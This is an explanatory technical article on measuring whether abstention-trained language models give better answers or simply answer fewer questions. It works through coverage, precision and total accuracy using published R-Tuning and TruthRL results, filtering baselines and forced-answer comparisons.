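# Better answers or fewer questions: testing accuracy gains in language models trained to abstain

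## Why precision rises when a model answers fewer questions

Developers can reduce a language model's hallucinations (plausible but false answers) by training it to abstain, which means saying "I don't know", or words to that effect, when it would probably get a question wrong. After this training, the model's precision, the share of attempted questions it gets right, usually rises. A reader can't tell from the new percentage alone whether the rise comes from better answers, a better choice of which questions to attempt, or merely fewer attempts.

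A system can get a larger share of its answers right by declining to answer some questions. Researchers had studied this trade-off, under the name of prediction with a reject option, for about sixty years when Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied it to deep neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They describe an abstaining system as two functions: f answers every input, and g is 1 when the system outputs f's answer and 0 when it outputs "don't know". In one experiment, they trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, and it got about 93.5% right when it had to label every one. Without changing the network or its labels, they then added a rule that showed a label only if the network's confidence in it reached a chosen threshold. With the threshold set for an error rate of 1%, the system labelled 78.6% of the test photographs and got 99.1% of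 those right.

### Three counts and four ratios

Graders of factual questions commonly sort responses into correct, wrong and abstained. Let C, W and A stand for the three counts, and N for their sum, the number of questions in the test. Four ratios follow:

- coverage = (C + W) / N, the share of all questions that receive an answer
- precision = C / (C + W), the share of answered questions with a correct answer
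- risk = W / (C + W), the share of answered questions with a wrong answer, which is one minus precision
- total accuracy = C / N, the correct answers as a share of all questions

Total accuracy equals coverage times precision. Precision can therefore rise while total accuracy falls, if coverage shrinks by a larger factor than precision grows.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. Precision is therefore 22/48, or about 46%, for the newer model and 24/99, or about 24%, for the older one, although the older model has slightly higher total accuracy. Because these are different models, the comparison cannot show how abstention training affects either one.

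Coverage can also rise from one version of a model to the next. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on a 41-topic test without web access, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

Many studies report a single score over all questions, which has to assign a value to abstentions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that total accuracy treats an abstention like a wrong answer. The hallucination rate, when it means W / N, treats an abstention like a right answer, and total accuracy minus the hallucination rate puts it halfway between. Precision leaves abstentions out of the calculation, so it doesn't reflect the coverage lost to them.

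### Training a model to decline, or filtering its answers

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain by continuing its training on questions paired with the responses it should give. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first ask the model every training question once, then sort the questions into a "certain" set if its answer matches the answer key and an "uncertain" set if it does not. In the main version of the method, every example response contains the correct answer, then a prompt asking whether the model is sure, and then "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. An evaluator can count "I am unsure" as an abstention. Because this version also trains the model on correct answers to questions it got wrong, it may change what the model answers as well as when it declines. A variant, R-Tuning-R, replaces the correct answers in the uncertain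 set with phrases such as "The answer is unknown", but still trains on the correct answers in the certain set.

The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and -1 for a wrong answer. Its training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then favours the responses with above-average rewards. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the average is -0.5, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. If both received -1, neither would have an advantage. An abstention is above average when the group has more wrong answers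 than right ones, and below average when it has more right answers than wrong ones. A correct answer is never below average. The same reward therefore pushes the model both to answer correctly and to abstain, and the final counts don't separate the two effects.

Training methods with the same name can differ considerably. To compare with their own method, Wei and colleagues built a version of R-Tuning that sampled 256 responses to each training question. It used "I don't know" as the target only when all 256 were wrong, which is a much stricter test of ignorance than one failed attempt.

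A threshold filter works outside the model. The model still answers every question, a separate step gives each answer a confidence score (a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right), and the system withholds answers that score below the threshold. The filter cannot correct an answer, so the number of correct answers can only stay the same or fall. An operator can change a filtered model's coverage by moving the threshold, whereas training determines the coverage of an abstention-trained model used as it stands.

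### One result with two possible histories

On a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the untuned model (the model before abstention training) answers every question and gets 500 right. After training, it answers 600 and gets 420 right. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the untuned model declined 400 questions at random.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Precision | Risk | Total accuracy |
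|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 500 | 500 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Abstention-trained model | 420 | 180 | 400 | 60% | 70% | 30% | 42% |
| Untuned model, 400 declined at random | 300 | 300 | 400 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Precision has risen from 50% to 70%. The trained model could have produced these counts by keeping all the untuned model's answers but withholding 320 of the 500 wrong ones and 80 of the 500 right ones. That would leave 420 right answers and 180 wrong ones. Precision would rise because 80% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 50% of all answers. If the answers don't change, precision can rise only when wrong answers make up a larger share of the withheld answers than of the full set.

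In the opposite case, the model declines 400 questions at random, and training improves its answers to the rest. Half of its original answers were right, so it loses about 200 right answers and 200 wrong ones. On the 600 questions it still answers, the untuned model had 300 right and 300 wrong. Training might have corrected 150 of the wrong answers and spoiled 30 of the right ones, a net gain of 120, which again gives 420 right and 180 wrong.

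If both models had to answer all 1,000 questions, the first would get 500 right, the same number as before training. The second would get about 700 right, assuming that its answers had improved as much on the questions it dropped as on the ones it kept. A model could also end with 420 right and 180 wrong through a combination of selective withholding and correction, for example by withholding 260 wrong answers and 140 right ones and making a net 60 corrections among the rest.

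Published accounts of TruthRL differ on how much of its improvement comes from better answers and how much from better choices about which questions to answer. Wei and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model better recognizing what it doesn't know, though they also report more accurate answers, particularly when the model has retrieved documents to work from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained models with the same reward and traced most of the method's advantage over a strong filter to better answers. The two accounts do not directly contradict each other, because their baselines differ. Wei and colleagues compared their models with prompted models and with models trained in other ways. A filter that already chooses well which questions to answer leaves the trained model much less room to improve on those choices.

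### What counts as an improvement

Better answers are the most familiar kind of improvement. On the same questions, the model corrects more errors than it introduces. Testing for this means comparing its old and new answers to each question.

A model also improves when it gets better at choosing which questions to answer, even though it could not answer any more of them correctly than before. At the same coverage, more of the questions it declines are ones it would have got wrong, so a user who acts on its answers will meet fewer errors. But abstaining also removes some right answers, 80 of them in the first history.

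Answering fewer questions does not by itself raise precision. If the model declines at random, precision stays at 50% in the table, but the hallucination rate over all questions falls from 50% to 30% because 200 wrong answers are no longer counted. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use random withholding to make this objection to the hallucination rate as a measure. Precision can also rise without training having improved the model's ability to choose which questions to answer. The untuned model may already produce usable signs of which answers are shaky, even though it answers every question. If filtering its answers by those signs also leaves 420 right answers out of 600, then training has changed how often the model answers but added no skill in choosing.

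Whether the first history shows a better choice of questions therefore depends on what the trained model is compared with. Almost any sensible pattern of declining will give higher precision than an untuned model that answers everything. A much stricter test is to compare the trained model with the same untuned model plus a filter set to answer 600 questions. If the filtered model got only 390 right, for example, the trained model would lead by 30 correct answers, and we would still need to work out how much of that lead came from better answers and how much from a better choice of questions.

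Separating the gain from better answers from the gain from answering fewer questions helps someone decide whether to train a model or only filter its answers. If the trained model's only advantage is that it declines the right questions, a good filter may achieve the same result without changing the model's weights, and the operator can adjust the threshold for each use. Retraining is a less precise way to control how many questions the model answers. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, the resulting coverages were within 5 percentage points of one another in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

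If the advantage comes from better answers, filtering the untuned model's answers cannot reproduce it. That is a reason to train the model, though not necessarily to train it to abstain. A developer could instead reward the model for accuracy alone and then filter the improved model's answers, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared abstention training with filtering on one model, Qwen3-14B. Each reinforcement-learning run required 12,096 generated responses, whereas the simplest calibrated filter required fitting two numbers to 500 question-answer pairs. But a filter can require more computation once the system is in use. One of the confidence scores that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested needs ten extra responses for every question, while an abstention-trained model either answers or declines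 in a single response.

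## What the published totals can prove

The best way to tell whether training improved a model's answers is to compare its responses question by question. Most results tables give only the total shares of correct and wrong responses before and after training, with abstentions making up the rest. These totals can still rule out some explanations. If training only taught the model to withhold some answers, without changing the others, the totals could change only in certain ways.

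### The limits of pure filtering

Let C, W and A now stand for the correct, wrong and abstained shares of all questions, with subscript 0 for the untuned model and subscript 1 for the trained one. Suppose the untuned model answers everything and a filter withholds answers until coverage falls to c. A filter cannot add correct answers, so total accuracy is at most C₀. Precision is total accuracy divided by coverage, so it is at most C₀/c, or 1 if C₀/c is larger than 1.

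In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the untuned model got 500 right and the trained model answered 600. The limit is therefore 500/600, or 83%, and the trained model's precision of 70% was well below it. If the trained model had answered 500 questions or fewer, the limit would have been 100%, so even perfect precision could not have shown that its answers were better.

A filter reaches the limit only if it withholds every wrong answer before any right one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this the perfect-ordering upper bound. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) describes a simulation that meets it exactly by drawing scores for correct predictions from one range and scores for wrong predictions from another. Real filters do worse. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this partly to confidence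 scores that rank some wrong answers above right ones, and partly to inputs so ambiguous that even the best possible model would sometimes get them wrong. Precision above the limit proves that some correct answers are new. But a trained model may give much better answers than the untuned one and still have a precision below the limit, so a result below it doesn't show whether any correct answers are new.

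Withholding answers at random leaves precision unchanged on average, which gives a second reference point. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) makes the same point about the declined questions, noting that when a method abstains at random, the share it would have answered wrongly is just the base error rate. If a trained model's precision lies between the random value and the limit, some filter of the old answers could in principle have produced it.

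### When the untuned model already abstains

Untuned models often decline some questions too. Wei and colleagues, for example, prompted their untuned model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. So a question that the trained model answers correctly may be one that the untuned model got right, got wrong or declined.

If total accuracy rises, at least C₁ − C₀ of the questions are newly correct. At most A₀ of those can be questions that the untuned model declined. The rest, at least C₁ − C₀ − A₀, must have changed from wrong to right. Since C₀, A₀ and W₀ add up to 100%, this minimum equals C₁ + W₀ − 100%. So if the share right after training and the share wrong before it add up to more than 100%, some questions must be in both groups.

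Wei and colleagues trained a version of TruthRL with a reward of -1 for abstentions as well as for wrong answers, and the model stopped abstaining. On one test, its total accuracy rose from 40.1% to 42.8%. This gain doesn't prove that its answers improved, because the untuned model had declined 15.4% of the questions. The totals are consistent with the model keeping all its old answers and gaining the 2.7 points by guessing at the questions it used to decline.

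### Two results from TruthRL

Wei and colleagues tested TruthRL on four sets of questions, with and without retrieval (giving the model documents to consult). The table below shows two of their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. The CRAG benchmark contains questions on finance, sports, music, films and general topics, and NQ (Natural Questions) contains questions people typed into a search engine. The correct and wrong shares come from the published table, and the other rows are calculated from those shares by subtraction and division.

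| | CRAG without retrieval, untuned | CRAG without retrieval, TruthRL | NQ with retrieval, untuned | NQ with retrieval, TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40.1% | 38.7% | 44.9% | 53.7% |
| Wrong | 44.5% | 16.3% | 50.7% | 24.9% |
| Abstained | 15.4% | 45.0% | 4.4% | 21.4% |
| Coverage | 84.6% | 55.0% | 95.6% | 78.6% |
| Precision | 47.4% | 70.4% | 47.0% | 68.3% |
| Limit for filtering the untuned answers | | 72.9% | | 57.1% |

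On CRAG, precision rose by 23 points, but it stayed just below the 72.9% that a perfect filter of the old answers would reach. The totals do rule out random withholding of unchanged answers, which would have left precision at about 47% and total accuracy at about 26%. They don't rule out much else. Here are three ways to arrive at the same published result, in percent of all questions:

| Untuned model → trained model | No answers corrected | Some answers corrected | Questions declined at random |
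|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 38.7 | 33.7 | 26.1 |
| Right → abstained | 1.4 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | 5.0 | 12.6 |
| Wrong → wrong | 16.3 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Wrong → abstained | 28.2 | 23.2 | 15.6 |
| Abstained → abstained | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Share of newly declined questions that had been wrong | 95% | 78% | 53% |

In the first column, the model learned only when to decline, and learned it almost perfectly. In the last, it declines no better than chance, and the whole rise in precision comes from corrected answers. Some corrections seem likely, because real filters usually fall well short of the limit that the model nearly reaches in the first column. But that is a guess about how well the model chooses which questions to decline, and the totals are not enough to confirm it.

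On NQ, by contrast, total accuracy rose by 8.8 points, and precision is 11 points above the limit for filtering. The untuned model had declined only 4.4% of the questions. Even if the trained model answered all of those correctly and kept every answer the untuned model got right, another 4.4% of all questions must have changed from wrong to right. That is nearly 9% of the untuned model's wrong answers. The true figure is higher if the trained model declined or missed any of the questions that the untuned model declined, or if it lost any right answers.

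Wei and colleagues report sixteen such comparisons in the same table, for two models on four question sets with and without retrieval. Without retrieval, TruthRL's correct and wrong shares are both lower than the untuned model's in all eight comparisons, so filtering alone could account for all eight results. With retrieval, its total accuracy is higher in six of eight, including all four with the Llama model. The stricter test, for answers that changed from wrong to right, gives a minimum above zero in only three comparisons, all for Llama with retrieval: 4.4 points on NQ, 1.3 on HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and 0.1 on CRAG. The CRAG figure is no larger than the rounding in the table, and sampling noise could produce a larger difference. These results fit Wei and colleagues' statement that answers improved particularly with retrieval, but they don't show that training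 failed to improve answers elsewhere.

A flat total can also hide changes in individual answers. On NQ without retrieval, the Llama model's total accuracy went from 43.9% to 43.8%. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, counted the answers behind a similarly small change in a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. After one kind of abstention training, the model lost 62 correct answers and corrected 41 wrong ones, which lowered its accuracy on 5,626 answerable questions by 0.37 points.

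A rise in abstentions also doesn't show how many of the withheld answers would have been right. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that changing the prompt, with no training, turned 378 answers into abstentions. Of those answers, 205 had been wrong and 173 right, judged by exact match with the reference answer. Counting them required the model's responses to each question under both prompts.

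### The truthfulness score

The main measure in Wei and colleagues' table is a "truthfulness" score, the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly, rather than precision or total accuracy. The score comes from *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark. There, human graders give 1 for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor errors, 0 for a missing one and -1 for an incorrect one. Automatic grading merges the first two grades, which leaves 1, 0 and -1.

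Unlike total accuracy, the truthfulness score distinguishes declining to answer from answering wrongly. Yang and colleagues found that when GPT-4 Turbo could consult web pages and a database, the share of questions it answered correctly rose from 33.5% to 43.6%, but the share it answered wrongly rose from 13.5% to 30.1%. Its truthfulness score fell from 20.0 to 13.4, although total accuracy alone would have shown an improvement.

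But the score also combines changes that a reader would want to see separately. *TruthRL* reports in its abstract that truthfulness rose from 5.3 to 37.2, for the Llama model on CRAG with retrieval. Of those 31.9 points, 7.8 come from a larger correct share and 24.1 from a smaller wrong share. Even this breakdown doesn't separate better answers from more abstention, because correcting a wrong answer raises the correct share and lowers the wrong share, while replacing it with an abstention only lowers the wrong share.

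A model that declines every question scores 0. An untuned model that is wrong more often than right has a negative score, so it can gain points by declining at random. On MuSiQue, a set of hard questions that take several steps to answer, the untuned Llama model with retrieval scores -60.5 and TruthRL scores -0.9. This gain of 59.6 points is the Llama model's largest on the four question sets with retrieval, but declining every question would have gained 60.5. TruthRL also raised the share of questions answered correctly from 12.5% to 15.0%, which is much better evidence of an improvement than the score.

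The number of points given for an abstention is also a choice. Wei and colleagues rescored the same CRAG responses twice, first deducting half a point for each abstention and then adding half a point. TruthRL had the highest score both times, but its lead over the untuned model was 23.7 points with the deduction and 40.0 with the addition.

### When total accuracy falls

Without retrieval, R-Tuning loses far more correct answers than TruthRL does. Averaged over the four question sets, its total accuracy falls from 32.1% before training to 19.9% for the Llama model, and from 22.7% to 9.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With retrieval, it rises slightly for Llama and falls by about a point for Qwen. These figures are for Wei and colleagues' own version of R-Tuning, so they may not apply to the original method.

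The totals for Llama on CRAG suggest that R-Tuning turned some right answers into wrong ones. Wei and colleagues describe the method as reducing hallucinations but also coverage, which suggests only a model that declines questions it could have answered. R-Tuning got 25.8% right and 39.5% wrong, so its precision was also 39.5%, down from 47.4%. If its answers hadn't changed, it would have withheld 14.3 points of right answers and only 5.0 points of wrong ones, which is much worse than declining at random and therefore a less likely explanation.

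Results from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on correct answers without any abstentions, support this reading. On the same questions, it lowered the Llama model's total accuracy from 40.1% to 28.9%. The fine-tuned model never abstained, so at least 11.2% of the questions must have gone from right to wrong. R-Tuning gave only 3.1 percentage points fewer right answers than the fine-tuned model but 31.6 points fewer wrong ones, so it seems quite good at choosing which questions to decline. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained differently, but it shows how a method can be good at declining and still leave the user with fewer correct answers and lower precision than the model had before training.

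### Checklist for a results table

1. Work out the correct, wrong and abstained shares for both models. Some papers make this easy: Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, report total accuracy on answerable questions, the share of those questions that the model declined, and its accuracy on the rest.
2. Check that the untuned model is the same model before training, with the same questions, prompt and documents, and find out what counts as an abstention. Yang and colleagues, for example, include empty responses caused by system errors.
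3. Compare the correct and wrong shares before and after. If the correct share rose, some correct answers are new. If neither share rose, a filter could have produced the result, though perhaps only an unrealistically good one.
4. Add the share right after training to the share wrong before it. Anything above 100% is the minimum share of questions that changed from wrong to right.
5. Compare precision before and after. If it fell while the model was declining more, then either the model chose badly or its answers got worse.
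6. Split any combined score back into its parts, and calculate what a model that declined everything would have scored.

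## Comparing answers on the same questions

Published totals are often consistent with several explanations, as TruthRL's results on CRAG were. An evaluator who can run both models can test more directly in two ways. One is to run the untuned model on exactly the questions that the trained model chose to answer. The other is to make both models answer every question and compare their forced-answer accuracy, which is the share of questions a model gets right when it can't abstain.

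### The untuned model on the trained model's questions

If training only taught a model to withhold some of its answers, the untuned model would give the same answers as the trained model on the questions the trained model still answers, and would get the same share right. A clear difference between the two models' scores on those questions means that some answers changed.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues made this comparison when they introduced R-Tuning in 2023. They called the untuned model's score on the questions where the trained model did not abstain Pretrain-W, and its score on the whole test Pretrain-T. They trained three base models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, separately on two datasets. ParaRel consists of questions about single facts, such as a politician's country of citizenship. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For each dataset, the training questions came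 from half of the topics, and the researchers tested the models on new questions from those topics and on questions from the other half.

Exact figures are available for R-Tuning-R, the variant that declines to answer outright. The last column is the trained model's score minus the Pretrain-W score, and all figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Test | Model | Coverage after training | Untuned, whole test (Pretrain-T) | Untuned, chosen questions (Pretrain-W) | R-Tuning-R, chosen questions | Gap |
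|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained topics | OpenLLaMA-3B | 44.65 | 36.23 | 71.48 | 82.79 | +11.31 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 44.11 | 37.79 | 72.23 | 85.95 | +13.72 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 44.00 | 41.53 | 78.51 | 87.06 | +8.55 |
| ParaRel, other topics | OpenLLaMA-3B | 40.80 | 30.18 | 46.73 | 44.04 | -2.69 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 28.07 | 34.44 | 63.09 | 69.54 | +6.45 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 30.16 | 34.48 | 68.99 | 76.13 | +7.14 |
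| MMLU, trained topics | OpenLLaMA-3B | 5.79 | 21.22 | 18.44 | 21.99 | +3.55 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 9.56 | 26.77 | 41.20 | 46.35 | +5.15 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 42.52 | 41.41 | 55.54 | 57.47 | +1.93 |
| MMLU, other topics | OpenLLaMA-3B | 2.41 | 25.44 | 27.27 | 24.55 | -2.72 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 12.96 | 31.09 | 44.01 | 55.56 | +11.55 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 48.32 | 47.60 | 62.53 | 67.31 | +4.78 |

Zhang, Diao and colleagues used Pretrain-W mainly to judge the trained model's choice of questions. The untuned model does well on the questions that the trained model answers, so they concluded that the trained model picks questions it can answer from what it learned in pretraining. The figures for the two larger models support this. On ParaRel's trained topics, the untuned LLaMA-13B got 41.5% of the whole test right but 78.5% of the questions that the trained model answered, which implies that it got only about 12%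 of the declined questions right.

In the same row, most of the rise in precision came from the choice of questions. Precision rose 45.5 points, from 41.5% to 87.1%, and the untuned model gains 37.0 of those points when it answers only the chosen questions. The other 8.6 points come from changed answers. Total accuracy could not have revealed this smaller gain, because it fell from 41.5% to 38.3%.

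The gap is positive in all eight comparisons for the two LLaMA models. OpenLLaMA-3B's results on MMLU mean little because it scored near the 25% expected from guessing. After training, it also answered only about 140 questions on the trained topics and 220 on the others, so its gaps amount to five or six questions.

Even a large gap doesn't show that learning to abstain improved the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same ParaRel questions, with no abstentions in the training data, raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy on the whole test from 41.5% to 66.5%. R-Tuning-R also trains on some correct answers and could have gained from them similarly. Part of that gain may come only from a change in the format of the answers. The untuned models had no instruction training, and the grader looked for the correct answer in the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of the response, so a model that learned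 to state its answer at once would score higher without learning any new facts. A fairer control would be the ordinarily fine-tuned model's score on the chosen questions, but the published comparison gives its accuracy only on the whole test.

### Why the chosen questions favour the trained model

The trained model can also score higher than the untuned model on the questions it chooses to answer, even when it is no better at answering overall. Suppose that each model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right when it must answer all of them, and that training turned 50 answers from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong. When allowed to abstain, the trained model declines 300 questions, including all 50 that training turned from right to wrong. The table adds one possible breakdown of the other 250 declined questions. Its last column shows the result if the untuned model had a confidence filter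 equally good at spotting its own errors.

| | All 1,000 | 700 the trained model answers | 300 it declines | 700 the untuned model's filter selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before and after training | 550 | 520 | 30 | 520 |
| Wrong before, right after | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Right before, wrong after | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong before and after | 350 | 130 | 220 | 130 |
| **Untuned model correct** | 600 | 520 | 80 | 570 |
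| **Trained model correct** | 600 | 570 | 30 | 520 |

The trained model gets 50 more right than the untuned model on the 700 questions it answers, a lead of about 7 percentage points. It would get 50 fewer right on the 300 questions it declines, but the Pretrain-W comparison leaves those out.

Any model that abstains well will produce some of this bias. It declines when its current answer is likely to be wrong, including on questions it answered correctly before training. The untuned model has to answer the same 700 questions, although some of the questions it is likely to get wrong are different. Even if the trained model declined only 30 of the 50 spoiled questions, along with 5 of the 50 corrected ones, it would still lead by 25 answers. If it declined both kinds equally often, the bias would disappear.

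The relation between the two tests is a weighted average:

gain on all questions = coverage × gain on answered questions + (1 − coverage) × gain on declined questions

In the example, this is 0.7 × 50/700 − 0.3 × 50/300, which is zero. Pretrain-W supplies only the gain on answered questions.

If R-Tuning-R would have missed every question it declined, its forced-answer accuracy for LLaMA-13B on ParaRel's trained topics would be 38.3%, about 3 points below the untuned model's. For the two smaller models on the same test, the trained model would still be slightly ahead in this worst case, at 37.0% against 36.2% for one and 37.9% against 37.8% for the other. In the other nine comparisons, the trained model would score lower than the untuned one. The true values are probably much better than the worst case, given how much ordinary fine-tuning helped on ParaRel, but Pretrain-W is not enough to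 establish that.

A negative gap is more informative because it appears despite the bias. On ParaRel's other topics, OpenLLaMA-3B trained with R-Tuning-R scores 2.7 points lower than its untuned version on about 5,700 questions that the trained model selected, so its answers to those questions got worse on balance.

Two more comparisons can address this bias. One uses the questions that the untuned model's own filter selects, with the threshold set so that it selects as many questions as the trained model answers. This set favours the untuned model, by 50 answers in the example. A trained model that leads on both this set and its own has probably improved, while one that leads only on its own set may just be right about different questions. The other comparison uses all the questions, so neither model's choices affect it. The "answering gain" that Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculate needs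 the same precaution. It is the number of corrected answers minus the number of spoiled ones, divided by the number of questions answered. Both are counted only among the questions that the trained model answers, so the measure has the same bias as Pretrain-W.

### Making a model answer everything

Both additional comparisons require the trained model's answers to questions it would normally decline. The simplest way to get them is to use an answer-only prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran TruthRL with a prompt that told the model to answer "I don't know" if uncertain and included that phrase among the sample answers. For models that were meant to answer every question, they used nearly the same prompt without the instruction or that sample answer.

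Both models should receive the answer-only prompt, because the option to abstain can also change an untuned model's responses. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact* gives an example from three models that were not specially trained to abstain.

In that 2025 paper, adding "Unknown" as a third choice to true/false questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models abstained on 34.5% of the questions. Replacing "Unknown" with random unrelated words had a similar effect, which suggests that the models abstained on some questions because there was an extra option rather than because they were unsure. Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions made little difference.

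With multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can also get an answer every time without relying on the prompt. Zhang, Diao and colleagues scored MMLU by taking the listed option to which the model gave the highest probability. This doesn't work for open questions, which have no list of options.

The main version of R-Tuning doesn't have to be forced to answer, because the model answers every question and then states whether it is sure. Its forced-answer accuracy is therefore the accuracy of all its answers, including those it marks as unsure. Zhang, Diao and colleagues report this accuracy for a related version, R-Tuning-U, which trains on the correct answer to every question and labels as "unsure" the half of the questions whose sampled answers varied most. They compared it with a model fine-tuned on the correct answers alone, so the main difference in training was the added statement of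 certainty.

R-Tuning-U was more accurate in most of these comparisons. With LLaMA-13B on ParaRel, it got 70.5% right on the trained topics, against 65.8% for the control, and 48.4% against 40.8% on the other topics. With OpenLLaMA-3B on MMLU's trained topics, it got only 23.3% right, against 25.5%. The way the control's answers were chosen probably didn't put it at a disadvantage, since taking the most common of ten samples often raises accuracy. The researchers called the improvement unexpected. They hypothesize that learning to predict certainty changes the model's internal representations in a way that helps with easier questions. The result is better evidence than the Pretrain-W result that learning to express doubt can improve answers, because it covers all the questions and the control learned from the same correct answers.

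### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

Another way to get an answer is to tell the model that abstaining earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, as part of a wider study of stated scoring rules. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring, then telling them that only correct answers earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. The precision figures in the table are calculated from the published shares.

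| | GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | o4-mini, scoring not stated | GPT-5-mini, scoring stated | o4-mini, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 43.5% | 21.1% | 22.1% | 20.3% |

Without the statement, GPT-5-mini trailed o4-mini by 4.6 points in total accuracy, compared with 2 points in OpenAI's earlier figures. With the statement, GPT-5-mini led by 1.6 points, or about 70 questions. Kalai and colleagues checked both differences with a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the two models' results on each question to see how often chance would produce a difference at least as large. The probability was below 1% in both cases.

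GPT-5-mini's lead in precision was 22 points when it could abstain freely and less than 2 points when both models answered nearly everything, so most of that lead came from declining questions. However, it was good at picking which questions to decline. Under the stated scoring, it answered about another 62% of the test, but the share of the test it got right rose by only 5.8 points. If its other results stayed the same, it got about 9% of the newly answered questions right, compared with 43.5% of those it had chosen to answer before.

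Total accuracy can therefore rank two models in the wrong order when one abstains much more. The size of the effect varies by model. In the same study, stating how answers would be scored raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46% but left Grok 4's unchanged at 49%.

### When a model keeps declining

Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that changing a trained model's answer rate by prompting remains difficult. When they added a confidence filter to TruthRL, they left its abstentions unchanged because the model had produced no candidate answers for those questions.

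*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that work from retrieved documents, gives an example of such a habit. Trust-Align trains models to answer only from the documents and to abstain otherwise, whereas the benchmark also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge. The two Trust-Align models attempted only 43.6% and 42.7% of the answerable questions, while every other configuration attempted at least 78.7%. They were also much better at abstaining when they should, with the smaller model's rate of correct abstention rising from 35.7% to 89.3%. But with attempt rates this low, a low score on the answerable questions could reflect either missing knowledge or a rule learned in training.

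If a model still abstains on some questions, an evaluator can calculate a range for its forced-answer accuracy, from its correct share to its correct share plus its abstained share. Under the stated scoring, the range is 21.8% to 23.3% for GPT-5-mini and 20.2% to 20.6% for o4-mini. The ranges don't overlap, so GPT-5-mini has the higher forced-answer accuracy. For a model that leaves more than half of the questions unanswered, the range is too wide to show which model is more accurate. Dropping the unanswered questions would not help, because the trained model's abstentions would again determine which questions are compared.

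A model can also comply with the prompt without giving a real answer, by returning a placeholder such as "[person]" or listing several possibilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instructed their automatic grader to mark both as wrong. Counting placeholders as abstentions would make the model look less willing to answer than it was, and accepting any list that contained the right name would make it look more accurate.

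The forcing prompt may itself make answers worse. To check, an evaluator can compare the model's accuracy under both prompts on the questions it answered without being forced. If accuracy on those questions is lower with the forcing prompt, the prompt partly caused the low forced-answer score. o4-mini provides a rough check, since it answered almost every question under both prompts and its accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. If the trained model still declines questions under the forcing prompt, the evaluator can instead compare it with a filtered version of the untuned model, a comparison that doesn't require either system to answer the questions it declines.

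## Building a confidence filter on the untuned model

A threshold filter on the untuned model is the baseline that abstention training has to beat. The strength of this baseline depends mostly on the confidence score. For example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that TruthRL was better at choosing which questions to answer than a filter using token probabilities, but no better than one using semantic entropy.

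### Four confidence scores

The four scores in the table are the ones Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested.

| Score | Extra work per question | Access to the model | Graded answers needed for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | Almost none | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | One short prompt | Token probabilities | None |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more responses, and comparisons of their meanings | Text only | None |
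| Probe | One small calculation | Hidden states | Thousands, once |

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and gives each token a probability that depends on the question and the text so far. If an answer has n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its mean log-probability is

s = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

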